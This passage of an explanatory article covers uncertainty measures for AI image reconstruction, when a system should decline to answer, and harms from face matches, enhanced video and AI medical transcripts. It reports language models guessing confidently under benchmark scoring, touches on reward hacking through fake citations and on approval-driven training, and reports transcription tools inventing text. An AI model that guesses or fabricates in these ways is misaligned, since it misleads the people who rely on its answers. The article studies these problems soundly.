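where θ is a cap that stops one coefficient from dominating. If the reconstructed coefficient is 8, the true one is 5 and the margin is 2, the score is 1. If the true one is 7, the score is zero. The average over all coefficients and test images measures a model's tendency to produce errors beyond its usual range.

Calculating the score requires the true image, so a developer can use it to choose between models but a hospital can't use it on a new patient. Li and colleagues compared two networks on galaxy images: a U-Net with 7.8 million parameters and Learnlets, which has about 22,000. When the amount of blur in the test images changed, the two had similar squared errors, but Learnlets had much lower hallucination scores. Li and colleagues also found that after a certain point in the U-Net's training, hallucination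 increased as the training objective continued to improve.

An inaccurate reconstruction can still get a low score, because CHEM calibrates its margins to each model's own errors. A model that is always badly wrong gets wide margins, and its errors may seldom exceed them. This could help explain why one model in the tests on ordinary photographs did worse than its rivals on squared error but was among the best on CHEM. Those tests also used only 200 image patches for calibration, with α = 0.01, so each margin depends on the second-largest of 200 errors.

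Li and colleagues compared their CHEM maps with the pixel intervals on a galaxy image. The interval widths were spread almost evenly over 98 per cent of the image, so they gave little indication of where to look, while CHEM concentrated on about 2 per cent. The actual errors were spread over an effective 43 per cent, which suggests that CHEM picks out a few striking deviations and leaves many ordinary errors unmarked. The comparison may also somewhat understate how useful the intervals can be, because their widths were predicted by a network trained separately from the reconstruction model.

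### When to decline

A measure of doubt becomes useful once somebody decides how much doubt is too much. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and silence earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

which is above zero only if

p > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the system should answer when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75 per cent if the penalty is three times the reward, and to 90 per cent if it is nine times the reward. For the blurry photograph in which B had a probability of 0.83, the system should answer if the penalty is three times the reward but decline if it is nine times.

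Declining to answer may be useful in itself, for instance if it sends the case to an expert. If declining earns *a* points and an error loses *c* points, the threshold for answering becomes (*a* + *c*)/(1 + *c*). With half a point for declining and a 1-point penalty for an error, the threshold is 75 per cent, the same as with no points for declining and a 3-point penalty.

The rule works only if p is the real chance of being right. A system that reports 0.9 for every dark photograph but reads only a quarter of them correctly will pass a threshold of 0.75 every time. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3, the system will average 0.25 − 0.75 × 3, or −2 points per photograph.

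### Tests that reward guessing

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score than declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests score language models this way, and that developers who optimise for such tests produce models that guess. They examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit for it, but possibly less than for a passable answer containing a falsehood.

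"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has about one chance in 365 of being right, so on a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing still scores higher on average than declining to answer.

Kalai and colleagues trace the falsehoods themselves to an earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Some facts, like the digits of an invoice number, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the collection appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to give false answers for at least 20 per cent of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to decline, but the scoring discourages it.

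They propose stating the penalty for errors in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. This is the rule above solved for c. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, and for t = 0.75 it is 3, although the paper mistakenly gives 2. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. Such a model never has to produce a confidence number. They want established benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because developers give separate hallucination tests less attention. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps the proposal. Its abstract, as reproduced by Synapse, calls tests that state their penalties "open rubric" evaluations.

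The argument shows that guessing is the best strategy under this scoring, but not how much of the guessing the scoring causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its reward for answering anyway, but do not separate them by experiment. For recordings, a control test with empty input could help separate them. No model could recover a plate number from a black frame, so one that returns a number has either not recognised the problem or not learned to decline.

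*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents two other explanations alongside the argument. One is that training on human approval favours answers that people like, a problem that changes to benchmark scoring would not correct. The other is a proof that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) maintains that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. The two claims may be compatible, because the proof counts any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, which could include "I don't know". A model that always declined to answer would be useless, but it would never state a falsehood.

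### Models that are told the penalty

Many current models barely respond to a stated penalty for errors. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models penalties of up to 100 points per error and let them decline to answer. On HLE, a set of very hard questions, the models almost never declined. Neither their stated confidence nor their accuracy changed much with the penalty, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

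The researchers then applied the c/(1 + c) rule to each model's stated confidence after it had answered. The scores below are averages for penalties of 10 or more, adjusted for the size of the penalty:

| Model | Its own decisions | Rule applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning version) | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |

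The rule improved every model's score. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. Even with the rule, though, all ten models scored below zero, which is what a program would score by declining every question. Their ECE on these questions ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, so many wrong answers had high enough confidence to pass the threshold. At high penalties, the rule must have helped mostly by reducing the number of answers, because the remaining answers still lost points overall.

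Other studies found that models respond somewhat to incentives. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews one in which leading models declined to answer more often as the penalty for errors rose, though not at the optimal thresholds. They made better decisions when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. In another study, models reacted far more to a reward for declining than to a penalty for errors. A system that calculated expected scores would treat the reward and the penalty alike whenever they led to the same threshold, so these models were probably responding to the wording or to habits from training.

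*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested whether a model's confidence has any effect on its decision to abstain. The researchers first measured models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. They used a statistical model to separate the effect of confidence from that of each question's general difficulty. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, confidence predicted abstention and, in one model, also caused it. This need not contradict the results on penalties, because a model may decline when its confidence falls below a certain level but fail to change that level when a user states a different penalty.

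Training a model to adjust how readily it answers to a stated confidence target has proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier method that put a randomly chosen target in each training question and rewarded the model accordingly. The hallucination rate stayed much the same whatever the target. The method's developers blamed the wide range of targets, which made it hard for the model to learn a consistent strategy. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reviews work in which models trained for a single error penalty did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high. For a product with one known use, such as reading plates at a toll gate, training for one penalty therefore looks more promising than relying on an instruction.

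Nearly all of this evidence comes from undamaged written questions. When an image is damaged, the model also has to detect the damage, and its internal confidence may stay high even when the image is very dark.

### Checking the input before the answer

A quality check examines the recording before the main system interprets it. A simple check for photographs might measure the average brightness, the share of pixels at their maximum value and the amount of fine detail. The check can reject a black frame even if the main system would have interpreted it with 90 per cent confidence.

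Suppose a plate reader receives 900 clear photographs and 100 dark ones. It reads 95 per cent of the clear ones correctly and 25 per cent of the dark ones. It reports a confidence of 0.9 for all of them, and each error loses 3 points. The rule sets the threshold at 0.75, so every answer passes. The clear photographs add 720 points and the dark ones subtract 200, for a total of 520. A check that removes all the dark photographs raises the total to 720. Each clear photograph adds 0.8 points on average, so the check would still improve on 520 if it also rejected fewer than 250 clear ones.

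This kind of check misses some problems. A camera that keeps sending its last good frame will pass, and so will a sharp photograph of a foreign plate of a type the plate reader wasn't trained on. Random noise may pass for fine detail. The check has to come before any enhancement, since an enhanced image may look sharp even when the original is degraded.

The right limit on image quality depends on the question. A photograph may be too blurred to show a car's plate number but still show its colour, so a single limit for all questions will reject useful images or accept useless ones. Confidence is specific to the question, so a confidence threshold can catch hard questions about good images, such as reading a worn character, which a quality check may miss. It makes sense to use both, because the quality check can catch dark images that the confidence threshold misses.

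### Several candidates instead of one

Declining discards whatever the recording did establish. Suppose a photograph leaves two characters of a plate in doubt. The first is B with a probability of 0.83 or 8 with 0.17, and the second is D with 0.6 or 0 with 0.4. If the two doubts are independent and the other characters are certain, the complete plates have these probabilities:

| Uncertain characters | Probability | Running total |
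|---|---|---|
| B and D | 0.498 | 0.498 |
| B and 0 | 0.332 | 0.830 |
| 8 and D | 0.102 | 0.932 |
| 8 and 0 | 0.068 | 1.000 |

If a wrong answer is as bad as a right answer is good, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.5, and the system should decline to name a single plate. It has still narrowed the search to four plates. A vehicle register might show that only one of the four belongs to a car of the right make and colour, which would be evidence that the photograph alone did not provide.

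Conformal prediction can set the length of such a list. The developer scores each calibration photograph by how low a probability the system gave the correct plate, finds the cut-off with the rank rule, and, for each new photograph, lists every plate whose score is within the cut-off. A long list indicates a poor photograph. As with the distance margin, the coverage guarantee holds only if the new photographs resemble the calibration ones. The order of the list also reflects the prior, so a detective should take care not to count it twice.

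Ranking works less well when there are too many possible answers to list. If a stain hides four digits of an invoice number and leaves no clue to any of them, 10,000 candidates are equally likely. A transcript with four marked gaps is more useful than a list of the first ten candidates, because it preserves the legible digits and shows which ones can't be read.

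## People acting on enhanced images and machine transcripts

A list of candidate plates shows the uncertainty in reading a photograph only if people pass on the whole list. If an analyst sends a detective just the first entry, the detective can't tell how many others would have fitted. People lose the same kind of information when a police department publishes one generated portrait as if it were a photograph, or when a clinic keeps a transcript and deletes the recording.

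### From a list of faces to one suspect

On the night of 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave with him. In August 2024, deputies arrested Robert Dillon for the incident at his home in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. Prosecutors dropped the charge over two months later, after his lawyer gave them evidence that he had been at work on the day of the incident, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is now suing the city and several officials on his behalf. Its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) describes the investigation in detail, but it is one side's account, and several of its statements about the face search are based on what Dillon's lawyers believe happened.

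Face recognition software converts a face into a list of numbers called a template. It compares the template of the submitted photograph, known as the probe image, with those in a database and returns the most similar faces, each with a score. The score measures how similar two templates are, not the probability that they belong to the same person. That probability also depends on how many other people would score as highly and on whether the person in the probe image is in the database. If that person isn't in the database, the software still returns a ranked list, even though every face on it belongs to someone else.

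FACES, a Florida database that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office can search, held over 38.5 million images in 2022. Suppose, for illustration, that an innocent person's image has a one in ten million chance of scoring 93 or more against a sharp probe image. About four such images would then reach that score. If a poor probe image raised the chance to one in a million, about 39 would. Even if the culprit's image were also in the group, a name picked at random from it would be right only about one time in 40. A police force could measure the real rates by searching for volunteers with progressively worse photographs, both with and without the volunteers in the database.

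The probe image in Dillon's case was poor partly because an officer photographed the restaurant's screen with his phone instead of taking a copy of the video. In the phone pictures, the man's face is low-resolution, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. CBS News reports that a 2015 training presentation for the search system had warned about off-axis faces and uneven lighting.

If the complaint is accurate, information disappeared at every step:

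| Step | What police had | What they passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the image | Surveillance video | Phone photographs of a screen |
| Face search | A list of possible matches | One name and "a 93% match on facial features" |
| Photo lineup | A witness's choice from six faces, with Dillon's included because of the search | A second identification |
| Warrant application | Dillon's denial, his account of a scar on his face, and no sighting of his vehicles in the county | The match and the lineup |

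The software returned a man who resembled the culprit, which is what a search for similar faces is meant to do. Most of the other failures had little to do with software. The man in the video had apparently ordered ahead, so the restaurant's records might have contained his name or phone number. The manager called him a regular customer, so older footage might have shown his face more clearly. The ACLU believes that police requested neither the records nor the older footage.

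Police checked licence plate readers, which had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the three days around the incident. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the readers were to record his vehicles if he had driven there. He could also have come in someone else's car. The result was still a reason for doubt, and the officer allegedly left it out of his warrant application.

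The photo lineup depended on the software's match, though it looked like independent confirmation. Dillon was in it because the software had found him similar to the man in the video, and the other five faces were chosen because they resembled Dillon. The manager, who had been busy with her work during the incident, wrote that she was "100% percent sure".

Suppose a face search gives a 10 per cent chance that a suspect is the culprit, and a witness would pick the real culprit from a lineup 80 per cent of the time. If she would pick an innocent suspect only 10 per cent of the time, her choice raises the chance of guilt to 47 per cent. If the software has found an innocent lookalike whom she would pick 60 per cent of the time, her choice raises it only to 13 per cent. A detective who uses the 47 per cent figure in the lookalike case counts the same resemblance twice, once in the search result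 and again in the witness's choice.

The ACLU counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after incorrect face matches, though poor photographs may not have contributed to all of them. In more than half of the cases, a witness picked the wrongly matched person from a lineup. Detroit and Indiana now prohibit arrests based only on a face match followed by a photo lineup.

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) explains that the ruling lets a suit against a detective continue, so it doesn't settle whether he is liable. The ruling's practical effect will depend on what courts accept as corroboration, since a lineup built around the match adds little evidence.

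### Generated faces and a sweatshirt

If someone enhances a photograph with a generative program before running a face search, some of the face comes from the program's training images rather than from what the camera recorded. In September 2026, Sheriff Drew Robinson of Martin County, North Carolina, took down an AI-altered picture that his office had posted after a break-in at a speedway. Investigators had used AI to clarify a blurry image. Public Radio East's *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence* mentions no wrong identification. But Robinson said that the software could misrepresent people, and his office will now use only unaltered images to identify suspects.

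Police in League City, Texas, used a design program with AI features to clarify a blurry booking photograph of a woman they had already arrested, then sent the edited image to the press. They said they had not meant to change her appearance, but an image generator can add details that its user didn't intend. Police1's *Texas police review AI use after edited mugshot draws scrutiny* reports that the department had no formal AI policy and plans to review its practices. It will also remind staff to take clear mugshots, which is the better remedy.

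Members of the public can use the same tools. In January 2026, people online tried to identify a federal immigration agent who had fatally shot a woman by using AI to generate his full face from a picture in which it was partly covered. In *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces, So How Do We Protect People Now?*, anlen and Ivens (2026), who work in human rights research, describe this case and argue that it removed the distinction between identifiable and unidentifiable pictures, because someone could compare the generated face with a database.

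That claim seems too strong for a covered face. A mask hides part of the face, so the generator has to invent that part based on what is visible. Searching a database with the generated face could easily lead to the wrong person.

Blurring or distorting an image may leave the original information in the file. anlen and Ivens describe a case from nearly 20 years ago in which a criminal used a spiral distortion to hide their face in photographs. Someone reversed the spiral in Photoshop, the program that had produced it. Because a spiral mostly moves pixels around, this recovered the actual face and led to an arrest. The experts whom anlen and Ivens consulted therefore recommend solid blocks of colour for people who need to stay anonymous.

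Police in Leesburg, Virginia, used AI more carefully after an armed robbery at a tobacco shop. They knew from a grainy surveillance picture and witness statements that the robber had worn a Ravens sweatshirt with a five on it. Kaplan reports in *Police use AI to highlight clothing of suspect* that they used ChatGPT to make a clearer version of the picture and published only the clothing, cropping out the generated face. A spokeswoman said that the generated picture would not be evidence, and that detectives would still go door to door and collect footage from nearby businesses.

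The Leesburg picture worked much like an artist's sketch. The generator might have got some details of the sweatshirt wrong, but the police already knew its main features from other sources. Removing the face also made the picture less likely to harm an innocent person.

Leads can be useful even when most are wrong, if police check them against evidence that doesn't depend on the same image. Suppose enhanced images produce 100 leads, and ten point to the right person. Phone location records that clear 99 per cent of innocent people and none of the guilty would leave the ten culprits and about one innocent person. A lineup of lookalikes, with the rates from the earlier example, would leave eight culprits and 54 innocent people.

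### Reporting a partly legible plate

Forensic examiners can report an incomplete result without reducing it to a single answer. *Beyond Blur* (Wang, 2026) discusses how to do this for licence plates in video. Wang objects to treating "blurred" as a diagnosis, because plates that look equally unreadable may have different problems, such as too little contrast, too few pixels or smearing from motion.

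The cause affects how the examiner should use the other frames of the video. If the characters are faint in every frame, combining many frames may make them clearer. If an obstruction moves across the plate, different frames may show different characters, and averaging the frames could hide a character that one frame shows clearly.

Even then, the evidence may support a reading of only part of the plate. In that case, Wang recommends leaving some positions unresolved or listing several candidates for a character. A detective can still look up the remaining possibilities in a vehicle register.

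The report should also state whether the examiner ruled out a character because of the image or only because local plates never use it, since a foreign or forged plate may use that character.

### Enhanced video in court

In *State v. Puloka*, a murder case in Washington State, the defence wanted to use AI-enhanced video and the prosecution objected. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone, but the footage was blurry. The defence hired a videographer, who processed it with Topaz Video AI and Adobe Premiere Pro. Resch reports in *When AI Invents the Pixels* that the videographer didn't know what videos the AI had learned from or whether it was generative. A forensic analyst testified for the prosecution that the AI had increased the number of pixels about sixteenfold, adding information and removing some of the original.

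When software increases an image's pixel count sixteenfold, it computes about 94 per cent of the final pixels. That figure alone proves little, because any enlargement to the same size computes as many new pixels. But with a standard method such as bicubic enlargement, another examiner can repeat the calculation and explain it to a jury.

On 29 March 2024, the trial court excluded the enhanced video. It applied the Frye test, which requires a new technique to be generally accepted in the relevant scientific community. The court decided that this community was forensic video analysts, not commercial video producers. It found that the analysts had not peer-reviewed or accepted the technique and could not reproduce it. It also concluded that the video could confuse jurors and lead to a "trial within a trial" about the software. The jury convicted the defendant in May 2024 after a trial that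 used the original footage, and he received a life sentence in June.

A trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but Resch knew of no published American decision that had admitted generative enhancement at trial. In his article, he advises defence lawyers on using the ruling against prosecutors. He suggests arguing that a generatively enhanced video is not a copy of the recording, since federal rules require a duplicate to reproduce the original accurately. The party offering the video would then have to defend it as an expert's reconstruction.

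Resch also objects that these programs can give different results for the same video. Reproducibility is a reasonable requirement, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. A manufacturer could make the output repeatable by using the same random numbers every time, but the program would still invent details, and users could no longer look for signs of them by comparing runs. Changes within one video can also be a sign of invented details, and Resch recommends looking for tattoos or lettering that change shape from frame to frame.

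Federal rule-makers have considered a more general standard. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes proposed Rule 707, which would apply when a party offers machine output without an expert witness. The output would have to meet the same reliability requirements as expert testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods. Simple instruments such as thermometers would be exempt.

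The rule would not have covered a video like the one in *Puloka*, which was offered with an expert witness. It would matter more for an enhanced video offered without an expert. Critics point out that the rule would apply only if the party offering the evidence admitted using AI, so it might not cover an enhanced picture presented as an ordinary photograph. Others fear that it would burden routine evidence such as surveillance footage, or that the cost of experts would favour wealthier parties.

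An advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* reports that the committee received more than 70 written comments and declined to advance the rule in May 2026. In June, a higher committee sent the rule back for further study. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project. A rule about trial evidence would have done little for Dillon, who spent a night in jail but never faced a trial.

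### Medical notes without the recording

The court in *Puloka* could consult the original footage, but for some medical transcripts no original recording remains. In October 2024, the Associated Press published *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an investigation into products based on Whisper. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using one made by Nabla, which transcribes and summarises conversations between patients and doctors. Nabla estimated that the tool had processed 7 million visits.

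Nabla said it knew that Whisper can invent text and was addressing the problem. But its product erased the original audio for what the company called "data safety reasons". OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains".

Clinicians had to edit and approve each note, although Nabla said this could change. Their review is a safeguard because they were in the room and would probably notice a nonexistent drug such as "hyperactivated antibiotics", which appeared in Whisper's transcript of one recording researchers examined. A false but ordinary symptom or dose is harder to catch, because the clinician can check it only against memory.

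Deleting the audio also makes it much harder to measure how often the notes are wrong. A hospital with recordings could compare a random sample of notes with what people said. If a visit contains 100 sentences and the system invents one in every 10,000, about one visit in a hundred would contain an invented sentence, or roughly 70,000 of the 7 million. Without the audio, a hospital would struggle to tell whether the real number was ten times higher or ten times lower.

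Consultations are confidential, so there are good reasons not to keep recordings forever. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Burke and Schellmann that she had refused to let a health network share audio of her child's appointment with outside companies. A reasonable compromise would be to keep each recording until the clinician has approved the note, and a small sample for longer with the patients' consent.

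Since 2024, researchers have found ways to make Whisper invent much less text during silence and noise, mainly by filtering its input or retraining parts of it. Those results don't show how accurate Nabla's current notes are. A better recogniser can't restore deleted audio, so errors in older notes may be impossible to find.

### Whether people act on displayed doubt

Showing the software's confidence next to a match could help, but people sometimes rely on a match even when the score is low. In 2015, Jacksonville detectives investigating a 50-dollar drug sale ran a poor-quality photograph through the face recognition system FACES. According to the ACLU, the software rated Willie Allen Lynch as a low-confidence match, but an analyst still sent officers his photograph and criminal history and called him the likely perpetrator. Police arrested him. Lynch says the match was false but could not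 get enough information to challenge it, so the case doesn't show that the software was wrong.

General warnings also failed in Dillon's case. The Jacksonville Beach police had a written policy that face search results were only investigative leads. Reason reports that Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, told local news that if anyone offered him a face match as probable cause, he would probably kick them out of his office. An investigator from the sheriff's office had run the search and reported the "93% match".

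These cases attracted attention because of the arrests, so we can't tell from them how often a warning makes an officer look for more evidence. Researchers could measure this in a controlled experiment. They would give all the officers the same case files, but show half the officers only the top score and the other half the full candidate list and a grade for the photograph. In some files, the culprit would be missing from the database. The researchers would need to count both wrong arrests and correct leads that officers abandoned, because a warning that made officers reject every match would also prevent wrong arrests.

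If the extra information made no difference, officers might have ignored it, or it might not have distinguished right matches from wrong ones. The researchers could tell which by calculating how well an officer who followed the scores exactly would have done. If that officer would have done no better, the software would need more informative scores before a clearer display could help.
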